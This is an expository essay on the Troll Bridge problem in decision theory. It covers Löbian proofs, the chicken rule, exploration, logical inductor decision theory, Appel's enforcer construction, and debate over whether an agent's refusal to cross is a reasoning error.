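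A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that a realistic agent doesn't need a proof to cross, because a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99% chance of gaining 10 would be enough. Demski answered that "a proof is still a proof". Once the agent has seen the Löbian argument, it becomes certain of the conclusion and no longer relies on the rule of thumb.

Another reader asked whether the Löbian argument applies to an agent that weighs probabilities. If □B means that PA proves B, step 3 fails, because the agent may not have found the proof and may still expect crossing to go well. If □B means that the agent itself finds a proof of B, step 3 works, but an agent with limited time finds only finitely many proofs, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover that case.

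Demski agreed that □B needs the second meaning and pointed to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. The bounded version needs extra assumptions because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. One of Critch's assumptions is that a logical system can check its own proof of ℓ symbols with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that this length is polynomial in ℓ.

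The bounded theorem holds only when the limit on proof length is high enough. An optimistic agent that searches only short proofs may never find the argument. It would then cross because of line 3 and get 10, while one that searches longer proofs would not cross.

An agent can also escape by keeping some doubt about what it has proved. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.99 instead of 1. B is false only if the agent crosses and gets 10, so this outcome has a probability of 0.01. If P(cross) is 0.015, the probability of getting 10 given crossing is two thirds, and crossing is worth about 3.3. If P(cross) is 0.5, crossing is worth −9.6. So whether a 1% doubt is enough depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to cross.

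In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this kind of escape "worryingly unprincipled". By ordinary standards, an agent improves its beliefs when it brings them closer to what it has proved, and doubting a theorem leaves it open to losing bets. It would be odd if the agent had to hold worse beliefs than it could in order to cross a bridge.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

Since the bridge is safe, one could make the agent cross now and then and learn from the results. Such exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, though, and *Troll Bridge* connects the two through a series of small changes.

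Line 1 is the chicken rule with probability zero in place of a proof, which is equivalent for the idealized agent. The next version raises the threshold, so the agent takes any action whose probability is below some small number ε. It does this because conditional probabilities can be unreliable for rare actions as well as impossible ones, since the agent has so little experience of rare actions. With ε at 1%, an agent that always turned left would become more than 99% sure of turning left, and would then turn right. Finally, the agent can use an outside source of randomness, such as a die, to decide when to try something unusual.

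Demski and Garrabrant recommend the threshold version for exploration because the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that it wasn't about to explore, it might again prove that it won't take some action, and spurious proofs could return. It could also treat exploratory rounds as a special case and never apply what it learned from them to ordinary rounds.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant points out that an agent that explores may take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule requires it, and the results may differ. Demski and Garrabrant's example is someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft that comes from a random impulse might be profitable, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but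 someone who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job. An agent that learned about theft from its random impulses would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is profitable.

The troll can exploit the same difference. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small fraction of rounds it explores, flipping a coin to decide whether to cross, and in the rest it follows its usual rules. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

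Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a particular round, and suppose the agent crosses in that round. A higher score can't be the reason it crossed, because it knows that staying yields 0. So either it was exploring or P(cross) was zero. An agent that knows it might explore gives crossing a positive probability unless its logic is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Therefore □B → B holds again, and PA proves that crossing yields −10.

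Experience won't correct the agent here. If it explores in 2% of rounds, it crosses in 1% of all rounds, and the bridge blows up every time, so its average payoff is −0.1 per round. If it also crossed in every ordinary round, it would still lose 10 each time it crossed while exploring, but its average payoff would be 9.7.

This version still assumes the agent knows every theorem. Logical inductors, which gradually improve their beliefs about mathematics, are a more realistic model of repeated play.

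### A learner that doesn't use logic

A simple reinforcement learner estimates each action's payoff from past rewards, usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally explores. It doesn't need a chicken rule because it doesn't prove anything about itself, but a troll can still punish it for exploring.

The outcome then depends on its first estimate. Suppose it explores at the same rate as before and initially expects crossing to be worth 1. It crosses in ordinary rounds and gets 10 each time. Occasional explosions lower its average only to about 9.8 per crossing, so it keeps crossing unless an early explosion lowers its estimate enough to stop it. If it initially expects −1, it crosses only when it explores, gets −10 each time, and becomes increasingly sure that crossing is a bad idea.

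The pessimistic learner started with unlucky beliefs, and the troll has kept it from correcting them. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* distinguishes this from the real bridge problem, in which the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start. Nor would it be puzzling if an EDT agent stayed away because it thought PA was probably inconsistent. The logical agent's refusal is puzzling because it follows from a proof that overrides the agent's initial confidence, however high.

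A troll that also blows up the bridge under any agent without a record of successful crossings would defeat every reinforcement learner, because no learner could ever build up such a record. But the learners would then have good reason to stay away, since nothing they could do would get them across. *Troll Bridge* compares this with refusing to put your hand in a fire that has burned you every time. The original problem seems different because the agent could apparently cross safely.

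### Can the agent do without the chicken rule?

In every logical version of the problem, the troll relies on the chicken rule or something like it. Without such a rule, the agent would have no dumb reason of this kind to cross, and the troll would have nothing to punish.

But the agent needs a rule for actions with probability zero. If it rejects them, spurious proofs again lead it to take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem.

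With the same change, the agent no longer expects an explosion, but it still doesn't cross the bridge. If PA proved that the agent stays, the agent would assign crossing probability zero and reject it, so it would stay. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent stays.

Demski calls this a catch-22 because the chicken rule leaves agents open to the bridge argument, but dropping it leaves them open to spurious proofs, which are much more common. Giving up the rule would require a different way of dealing with spurious proofs, perhaps a complete theory of what would follow if an agent did something that it provably won't do. Demski also leaves open that the bridge problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

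## Can an agent that learns about logic from experience keep crossing?

The EDT agent that stays off the bridge knows every theorem from the start, so it never tries to cross. A more realistic agent would begin with poor beliefs about logic and improve them. It might cross hundreds of times, collecting its reward each time, before it found the argument against crossing. Whether it would then stop depends on how it revises its beliefs when a proof conflicts with its experience.

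### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for learning about logic. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure about such facts and still be sensible, and pictures its beliefs as a stock market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is its probability for φ, so 50 cents means 50%.

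Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes results. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. Its running time on day n can grow only as a polynomial in n, and its orders must change continuously as prices change. Continuity matters for sentences like one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy this sentence below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. If a trader's orders change continuously, there is always a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

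A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss. Garrabrant and colleagues measure gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents, and from then on it makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day.

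A trader can profit even from shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5. Once the theorem prover publishes "φ or ψ", the bundle is worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. "Efficient" here means running in polynomial time, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this choice isn't crucial. The criterion weakens the traditional requirement that a rational agent be immune to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee it a loss. Only an agent that knows all of logic could meet the traditional requirement, because anyone who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against it.

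Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. It assigns each trader a budget, combines the traders into one large trader that includes more of them every day, and searches for prices at which the large trader would buy or sell almost nothing. The exact budget rule matters a great deal at the bridge.

Many good properties follow from the criterion. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. Prices can also become accurate before the theorem prover finds a proof. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. PA can prove it for each particular input n by tracing the program's run, but that may take far more than n days. By day n, a logical inductor has learned the pattern and gives the claim about input n a price near 1.

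A logical inductor based on PA also comes to trust PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that PA has no contradiction at all stays below 1 even in the limit, since PA can't prove this. Such an agent seems well suited to the bridge, because it thinks its logic is probably sound but isn't certain.

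These guarantees concern the long run, so the market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on day 23. The price of a sentence can therefore reach $1 later than the day its proof appears, a delay the idealized EDT agent was not allowed.

### Turning prices into decisions

Suppose the agent faces one decision a day. Let Aₙ be its action on day n and Uₙ its utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early prices can be so inaccurate that this ratio exceeds 1. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1.

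Expected values come from prices too. On day n, the expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

On day 4, this is the average price of the four sentences "X > 0", "X > ¼", "X > ½" and "X > ¾". The agent scores each action by computing the same average with probabilities conditional on that action, then takes the action with the highest score. This is EDT with market prices as its probabilities, and people who work on it call it logical inductor decision theory.

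If an action can yield only 1 or 0, its score is the conditional probability of getting 1. Suppose "the agent crosses" costs 60 cents and "the agent crosses and gets 1" costs 54 cents. Crossing then scores 54/60 = 0.9.

Traders can bet directly on a conditional probability. If the market's probability of getting 1 given crossing is 0.9, a trader who thinks this is too low buys one share of "crosses and gets 1" and sells 0.9 shares of "crosses". The two trades cost nothing overall. The trader gains 10 cents if the agent crosses and gets 1, loses 90 cents if it crosses and gets 0, and breaks even if it doesn't cross, because both kinds of share are then worthless.

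### Nobody sees the results of an untaken action

The last of these possibilities causes trouble. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives this kind of agent a choice between $5 and $10 every day. He describes a logical inductor that never learns that $10 is better, although one would expect any logical inductor to learn this.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it spends everything it has on conditional bets that taking the $5 pays 5 and that taking the $10 pays nothing. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its absurd bets about the $10 cost it nothing because the agent didn't take the $10. The next day the trader has all its money back and can do the same again.

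Garrabrant regards this as the same phenomenon as the spurious proofs that trouble proof-based agents.

In the discussion below the post, one reader suggested giving money to traders who bet that each action has at least a small probability. The reply was that this wouldn't hurt the rich trader, because its bets about the $10 lose only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. It isn't enough for the market to assign that action some probability. According to another comment, the five-and-ten problem has an easier solution, since the agent can prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If its prices obeyed elementary logic and jumped to $1 for anything proved, it would take the $10. The example is meant to stand for harder problems in which the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalize from experience.

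Garrabrant's first remedy was to have the agent explore. The rich trader loses money whenever the agent explores and takes the $10, and eventually the agent takes the $10 on nearly all other days too.

The agent can keep its exploration unpredictable by exploring only on days when a particular sentence is true. This sentence is like the one that was true exactly when its price was below 50 cents, but with a threshold of 1 cent. Its price settles near 1 cent and it is true on about 1% of days, but no efficient trader can tell which days.

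Exploration has its own dangers, because an agent that explores over many decisions will sooner or later do something terrible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an exploring agent would eventually press.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, as in the security guard example. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it can't foresee exploration either. Its prediction is the same whether the agent explores into the $5 or the $10, so the $10 always looks slightly better on those days. The agent ends up taking the $10 almost every day and misses the larger reward.

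*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* fixes this second fault by using the market differently. The agent first uses prices from a much earlier stage, day f(n) instead of day n, to choose a policy for acting on the later prices. At the early stage it can't yet work out what the predictor will say, so its choice of policy is still evidence about the prediction, and it picks a policy that earns the larger reward. The post calls this a dirty trick because nobody has a principled way to choose f. The method handles several awkward problems, but not the bridge.

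### A new bridge every day

In the version of the bridge problem for logical inductors, the agent comes to a bridge every day. It gets a reward of 1 for crossing and 0.5 for staying, but 0 if it crosses as a result of exploration, because the troll then blows up the bridge.

Suppose the agent still explores on 2% of days. If it also crosses on every ordinary day, it crosses 99 times in every 100 days, 98 of them safely, so crossing scores about 0.99. If it stays on every ordinary day, crossing scores 0. Once the agent has either habit, its experience supports keeping it.

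So far this is no worse than the position of a reinforcement learner, which crosses if it starts out optimistic. But *Troll Bridge* says that starting out optimistic isn't enough for a logical inductor. The agent may cross for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. Demski calls this even more frustrating than the earlier versions. He leaves out his proof of this result, which he describes as a little more complicated than the one for an agent that knows every theorem.

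His earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* does contain a sketch, which he credits mainly to Eisenstat and says he hasn't checked in detail. Let Bₙ be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0". The sketch follows the earlier argument about an agent that explores, with market prices in place of perfect knowledge of logic. Suppose the theorem prover has published a proof of Bₙ by the time the agent decides on day n. The price of "crosses and gets 1" should then be close to zero. If n is large enough, crossing therefore scores less than 0.5, so the agent can cross only because it is exploring, in which case it gets 0.

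This shows that if a proof of Bₙ appears in time, Bₙ is true. By a suitable version of Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that Bₙ holds for every sufficiently large n. From then on, it crosses only when it explores. Policy selection delays this but doesn't prevent it, because the early market eventually contains the proof, however slowly f grows.

Much depends on the words "large enough". Suppose the published proof has lowered the price of "crosses and gets 1" to δ. The score of crossing is δ divided by the price of "crosses". That second price may be as low as 0.01 if the agent is expected to cross only when it explores, so δ must be below 0.005 to guarantee a score below 0.5. A logical inductor's prices eventually get that close to the truth, but the argument requires that they do so by the day of the decision and that the agent can prove they will.

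### A rich trader in favour of crossing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the sketch for this reason. He warned that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both need to be handled very carefully. As a test case, he asked what happens when a trader with 90% of the money in the market really wants to cross the bridge and tries to do so.

On ordinary days crossing pays 1, so this trader wins its bets and gets richer. It survives being tested every day, whereas the trader that made the agent take the $5 survived only because nobody tested its bets. If this trader can keep the price of "crosses and gets 1" from falling even after a proof of Bₙ appears, the sketch fails.

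Demski answered that it depends on the kind of logical inductor. In some versions, the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as the theorem prover publishes it. A rich trader who bets against a published theorem is then eliminated immediately, and the proof sketch works. Demski expected a similar result in versions where the price only rises quickly, but he could see how the difference might block the proof and agreed that someone should check.

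Appel did so in early 2018 by going through the details of the algorithm. For the version in which prices jump, Appel agreed that the agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

The standard version also seemed to allow failure, for an unexpected reason. The algorithm's budget rule scales down a trader's orders if the trader could lose more than its budget under some assignment of truth values not yet ruled out. But once the theorem prover has published a sentence, every remaining assignment makes it true. Buying it for less than $1 then can't lose money, so the budget rule doesn't limit how much a trader may buy.

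Suppose the rich trader at the bridge has $1,000,000, and a proof of Bₙ appears. A trader with a budget of one cent can now sell a trillion shares of "crosses and gets 1", because the proof guarantees that it will never have to pay out on them. The largest number that traders have time to write down grows extremely fast each day, so no trader is rich enough to buy all the shares that can be offered. The price therefore collapses, and the agent stays. The appearance of a proof thus makes its conclusion true, which is what an argument from Löb's theorem requires.

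The same loophole undermines Garrabrant's example of the agent that always takes the $5. Appel imagines a rich trader betting that anyone who takes the $10 will be mauled by wolves. If the theorem prover publishes a proof that taking the $10 yields 10 and no wolves, a tiny trader can bet without limit on the proven result and overwhelm the rich one. The agent then takes the $10. But a spurious proof about the $10 could presumably have the opposite effect if it appeared first. Appel strongly suspected that one could make any given logical inductor settle on either the $5 or the $10 by choosing the order in which proofs appear.

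*Troll Bridge*, published the following year, claims that the agent will stop crossing. Appel's finding partly supports this claim by showing how a proof could outweigh any amount of favourable experience in the standard algorithm. Neither Appel's analysis nor Demski's sketch shows that every logical inductor must stop, and the logical induction criterion allows markets that work quite differently from the standard algorithm.

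### Limiting how much traders can bet

Appel also proposed a version of the algorithm that closes the loophole. In this version, a trader may move only a limited number of shares in a day, even if the trade carries no risk. The limit depends on the trader's budget and its record. Each new bet lowers the limit by the most that the bet could lose, and the limit rises again as bets pay off.

A proof then no longer guarantees belief. If a proof of Bₙ appeared, traders would still want to sell "crosses and gets 1", but each could sell only so many shares, and a rich enough trader could buy them all and keep the price from falling. The agent would then cross despite the proof and get 1 if it wasn't exploring. The step from "Bₙ is provable" to "Bₙ is true" fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is sound, it also never proves Bₙ for an ordinary day on which the agent crosses, because Bₙ is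 false on such a day.

Strictly speaking, the result is not a logical inductor. After the theorem prover publishes a sentence, the sentence's price may take a while to reach $1, and an efficient trader whose bets grew quickly enough could make unlimited money from the shrinking gap. Appel argues that every good property in *Logical Induction* still holds, because nearly all the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs keep their bets small relative to their wealth, and the rest can be rewritten to trade at most one share a day.

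### The enforcer

Blocking the argument against crossing isn't enough to make the agent cross, so Appel adds a special trader, the enforcer, which starts with a large budget and bets that crossing will succeed.

The enforcer waits until the market values staying at about 0.5. It then buys conditional bets on a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. The lower the price, the more it buys, and at 50.5 cents it would spend all the money it started with. So as long as the enforcer doesn't run out of money, crossing scores at least 0.505. By then staying scores less than that, so the agent crosses every day it isn't exploring.

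To stop the agent, the other traders would have to sell the enforcer more of these bets than it can afford. They would be selling the bets for about 51 cents each, and the bets nearly always pay $1. With the earlier figures, a seller loses 49 cents on 98 crossings out of 99 and gains 51 cents on the other one, for an average loss of about 48 cents per bet. The sellers can succeed only if a run of explosions happens early, before they have lost too much.

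Appel treats the contest as a game between two gamblers, the enforcer and all the other traders combined. Every share that one side buys comes from the other, apart from small rounding errors. The other traders can therefore gain only what the enforcer loses, plus a fixed amount that they can win from one another before the losers go bankrupt. This limits how much they can bet against the enforcer, and a sufficiently rich enforcer starts with well over that amount.

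For the last step, Appel needs a result related to gambler's ruin, the classical result that someone who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. The related result is that a gambler playing an unfavourable game against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. Appel was extremely confident that this holds but did not prove it. If it holds, the probability that the agent keeps crossing can be made as high as one likes by giving the enforcer more money at the start.

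The analysis also depends on when results reach the market. If news of explosions arrived at once while news of safe crossings took years, the enforcer would keep paying for its losses without collecting its winnings, and it could run out of money even though its bets were correct. So Appel assumes that the order in which results come in doesn't favour explosions, which holds if the agent observes what happened each day. The analysis also assumes, for simplicity, that the market has no information about a day's payoff until the result comes in, and that exploration is truly random, when it is only unpredictable to efficient traders.

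Even granting all this, the agent keeps crossing because someone gave the enforcer its money. An equally rich trader that sold the same bets whenever they cost more than 49 cents would keep the agent off the bridge except when exploring, and would win every bet that counted. The cap on bets would protect this trader too, just as it would protect the trader who warns of wolves if it were proved that there are none.

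Still, this would be an improvement, because favourable starting beliefs could get the agent across. The outcome would depend on those beliefs, as it does for the reinforcement learner. But Appel called the construction a hack and expected a true solution to work without exploration.

### Is there a reason to let beliefs lag behind proofs?

Appel's agent crosses because it doesn't fully believe what it has proved. Demski calls this kind of escape unprincipled in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. If the theorem prover has published a sentence and the sentence still costs 97 cents, whoever buys it makes a guaranteed 3 cents. An agent that improved its beliefs by closing such gaps faster would at some point stop crossing.

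Appel's results weaken this objection but don't fully answer it. If all the useful theorems survive, the agent loses little that anyone has cared about so far. This shows that the lag is tolerable, but the only reason to prefer it is still that it happens to help at the bridge. Demski considers the approach interesting and says that someone should pursue it further, especially if they can find another reason to prefer the lag.

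He would rather have an agent that becomes certain of whatever it has proved and crosses anyway. He raises the possibility of changing the conditional bets instead of the prices. At present, a trader builds such a bet out of ordinary shares, including shares in "crosses and gets 1". A proof of Bₙ makes these shares worthless, so the conditional probability has to drop to zero. The market could instead offer a basic contract that pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets 1, and refunds the buyer if the agent doesn't cross. If traders bought and sold this contract directly, its price could follow the record of actual crossings and wouldn't have to change because of the proof.

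Demski admits that this is a radical step, since it gives up the ratio formula for conditional probability even where the formula is well defined. He had not worked out how such contracts would function in a logical inductor. He thought that someone had once done something similar, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He suspected that the earlier version had also responded to proofs.

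## Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Fixing the agent is worthwhile only if it should cross the bridge. Much of the discussion in the comments on *Troll Bridge* is about whether the agent has reasoned badly at all.

### The charges against the agent

Demski mainly objects that the agent's certainty is circular. Nothing in the description of the bridge makes an explosion likely. The agent expects one because crossing would be a sign of a fault, but crossing is a sign of a fault only because an agent that expects an explosion has no good reason to cross. Without that expectation, the agent that weighs probabilities would cross and collect 10.

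This certainty also makes the agent stay however small the loss and however unlikely an explosion seemed at first. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, calls this "a very odd stance" and asks how the agent can trust an argument whose conclusion is that the agent's own logic is broken. Casper thinks the agent can learn nothing useful from the supposition, so it should keep its earlier expectations.

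The proof-based agent also seems to think that it controls whether arithmetic is consistent. One reader of the post questioned the word "control", arguing that a man who jumps off a roof only if he can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski replied that the agent needn't have any opinion about control. It rejects crossing because of what crossing implies about PA, as it would if crossing could break PA. Supporters of CDT likewise complain that EDT treats correlation as causation, although no supporter of EDT would describe the theory that way.

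### How good is the comparison with the smoking lesion?

Demski supports the complaint by matching the bridge with the smoking lesion point by point:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll's bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action it promotes | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent refrains | Smoking is correlated with cancer | Crossing provably goes with an explosion |
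| What seems absurd | Giving up smoking | Being sure of the explosion |

The two problems are similar, but their payoffs differ. Susan's lesion threatens her whether or not she smokes, so smoking leaves her better off by 1 whether or not she has the lesion. The troll strikes only if the agent crosses, so staying protects an agent whose logic really is faulty, and no dominance argument favours crossing.

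In this respect the bridge is closer to Egan's psychopath button, which can harm Paul only if he presses it. Most people agree with EDT that he shouldn't, so it can't always be wrong to reject an action because taking it would reveal a dangerous fault. But Paul believes from the start that only a psychopath would press the button, while the agent at the bridge forms a similar belief about crossing only by thinking about its own decision.

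Susan also responds to the odds. With the figures used earlier, her probability of cancer is 0.245 higher if she smokes, so even under EDT she would smoke if the disutility of cancer were less than about 4, whereas the agent at the bridge has no such threshold.

The tickle defence helped Susan by letting her detect her craving before she chose. Casper points out that it fails when the correlation is perfect. Suppose an honest and infallible predictor tells Susan that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. However well she knows her cravings, smoking would still mean she has the lesion, so an EDT agent in her place abstains. Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help her either, because abstaining still looks best once she supposes that she will abstain.

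The correlation at the bridge is perfect too, since the agent has proved it. The closest equivalent to a craving is the agent's own probability of crossing. The troll strikes only if this probability is zero, because only then does the chicken rule make the agent cross. An agent that could see that its probability was positive would know that the rule didn't apply. But it has also proved that it crosses only because of the rule, so it would become certain that it will stay. Crossing would then have probability zero and no score. Unlike Susan's correlation, which self-knowledge can weaken, the agent's comes from its knowledge of its own code.

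### The case for the agent

A reader restated the proof-based agent's reasoning in a way that makes it sound sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it had better not cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, though he didn't find it obviously sane either.

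Another reader imagined the agent replying in its own defense that of course it can affect whether PA is consistent, and so can a rolling ball. If someone who reasons in PA saw the ball stop and also keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent. We assume this can't happen, but an agent that can't prove PA consistent isn't entitled to assume that. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent.

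Demski replied that PA does prove that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling. The agent can be certain of that and still be unsure whether PA is consistent, because its doubt is about its axioms, not the world. The reader answered that "PA is consistent" can mean two things. The first is that no statement is true together with its negation, which the agent believes. The second is that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The agent can't prove this, and it is what the troll checks. The distinction seems right, but it weakens the comparison with the ball, because the ball's behaviour depends only on the first meaning.

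The same reader had a better argument, which starts from the fact that the agent's belief about itself is a theorem. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent and to expect an explosion, so the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. An agent that refused to act until it was sure of its own consistency would never act, because no such certainty exists, but it wouldn't be making an error.

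A third reader accepted the observer's inference about what a crossing would reveal, but denied that the agent should use it when deciding, since the agent wants to know what crossing would cause. Demski said that this was exactly the problem he had in mind.

One test of whether it is always wrong for an agent to reason from its action back to the facts behind it is a bridge that is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. Here it seems fine for the agent to think, "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is." But the agent doesn't need this inference. Because a proof of safety would make the bridge safe, PA proves by Löb's theorem that it is safe, without referring to the agent.

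The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe exactly when the agent would decide to cross. The reply was that this link isn't enough to justify crossing. An agent should still stay if it knows that the bridge is unsafe and that it won't cross, even though it then also knows that the bridge is safe if and only if it crosses.

Demski objects that it is absurd to be sure of an explosion merely because one is sure of it, and that agents who think this way do badly. He does not directly object to an agent thinking it could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA rules out.

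### Rejecting a queen sacrifice

Demski tried to show what was wrong with the reasoning with a chess example. You see that you can put your queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. But you reason that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the moves that follow. You conclude that you would probably bungle them too, so you decide against it. Demski thinks this is backwards, and that you should work out where a move leads before you judge whether only a poor player would make it.

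The reader who had asked for an example wasn't convinced. If your skill varies from day to day and your last few moves were bad, you should avoid plans that require precise play, and you can work this out in advance.

He also described a chess player whose moves come from a vote among three internal routines. The first plays good chess, the second favors moving big pieces, and the third tries to win given what the other two will do. Two possible moves lead to a gambit that wins 80% of the time if the first routine alone chooses the later moves, while a safe move wins 75% of the time. The second routine would ruin the gambit, and it gives some support to only one of the two gambit moves. The third routine is right to vote against that move, because if it won the vote, that would be evidence that the second routine has a lot of influence and that the gambit will fail.

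Demski conceded that a move that looks dumb can be good evidence of later mistakes, and that if the agent at the bridge is reasoning this way, its reasoning makes sense. But he maintained that the move must look dumb for some reason other than the mistakes it predicts. Otherwise the move is bad because you would play badly after it, and you would play badly because the move is bad.

Some made-up numbers show how such a circle can sustain itself. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that you are a poor player. The sacrifice wins 90% of the time for good players and 10% for poor ones, and a safe move wins 60% of the time for anyone. Poor players make the sacrifice half the time. If good players make it only 2% of the time, the chance that you are a poor player, given that you make it, is

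(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.57.

The sacrifice then wins about 45% of the time, so you should play safe. If good players always make the sacrifice, the chance that you are a poor player falls to about 3%, and the sacrifice wins about 88% of the time.

If good players avoid the sacrifice because of this calculation, their avoiding it makes the calculation correct. If they all made the sacrifice, making it would be correct too. With real chess players, you could find out which case holds by looking up what good players do. The agent at the bridge can look only at its own decision, and by Löb's theorem it reaches the pessimistic answer.

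Demski was willing to excuse the proof-based agent for refusing to cross. It acts only on proofs, so it has a reason to regard crossing as out of character before it considers any circular argument. The agent that weighs probabilities has no such reason, because it routinely takes calculated risks, and Demski calls its reasoning "absolutely circular". He adds that his own defences of EDT work for the chess example but not for the bridge.

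The defenders are right that even the probabilistic agent's belief is true, but it is true because of the agent's decision rule. A program that simply crossed would get 10 with the same troll, so the mistake seems to be in the rule.

### Is the troll fair?

That argument fails if the troll would punish any way of deciding to cross. Demski doesn't claim that such trolls are common. He uses outlandish examples because it is hard to work out what a theory of counterfactuals implies in complicated real situations, but these examples still have to be fair.

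One reader couldn't find a definition of a "dumb reason" that defeats only EDT agents. Suppose it means crossing even though PA proves that crossing yields −10. The following argument then applies to any agent that compares its expected payoffs from crossing and staying, however it arrives at them. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10." If B is provable and the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge, so B is true. Thus □B → B holds, and by Löb's theorem B is provable. The troll therefore blows up the bridge under every such agent that crosses.

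The reader's own definition also required the agent to think that crossing would turn out well. This leaves a loophole for agents that expect staying to be even worse than −10, but the reader thought that expectation was silly and suspected that a troll might punish it too. Without this requirement, the argument doesn't depend on the agent's code. Even a program whose only instruction is "cross" gets −10, so EDT can hardly be to blame.

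Demski answered that this definition begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether an agent should always go along with such a proof, and this troll punishes any agent that doesn't. He thinks a critic should choose the troll's criterion to suit the theory being tested, so that the theory's defenders would agree that the reasoning it punishes looks bad. For instance, someone who thinks agents should choose by proofs should accept that an inconsistent logic is a bad basis for choosing.

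*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* applies a similar standard to a troll that punishes every agent whose way of deciding differs from EDT. An EDT agent won't cross, and the troll blows up any other agent that does, so no agent should cross. The case therefore poses no dilemma, and refusing to cross doesn't count against EDT.

The version in which the troll reacts to the chicken rule does better by this standard, because no supporter of EDT would give "I was certain that I wouldn't" as a reason for crossing. Its weakness is that the agent's designer included the rule on purpose, and Demski admits that it is unclear whether an action taken under the rule is bad by the agent's own standards.

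The troll that checks PA's consistency is more controversial. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory have told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent. They don't think this reasoning is bad, so they consider the problem unfair. Demski accepts that his case against their theory depends almost entirely on this point.

### Could the agent stop thinking in time?

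The reader who questioned the troll's fairness also had a plan for crossing. They would reason that the troll punishes only bad reasons, conclude that a generally reasonable person like themselves will probably be fine, and then cross without thinking any further.

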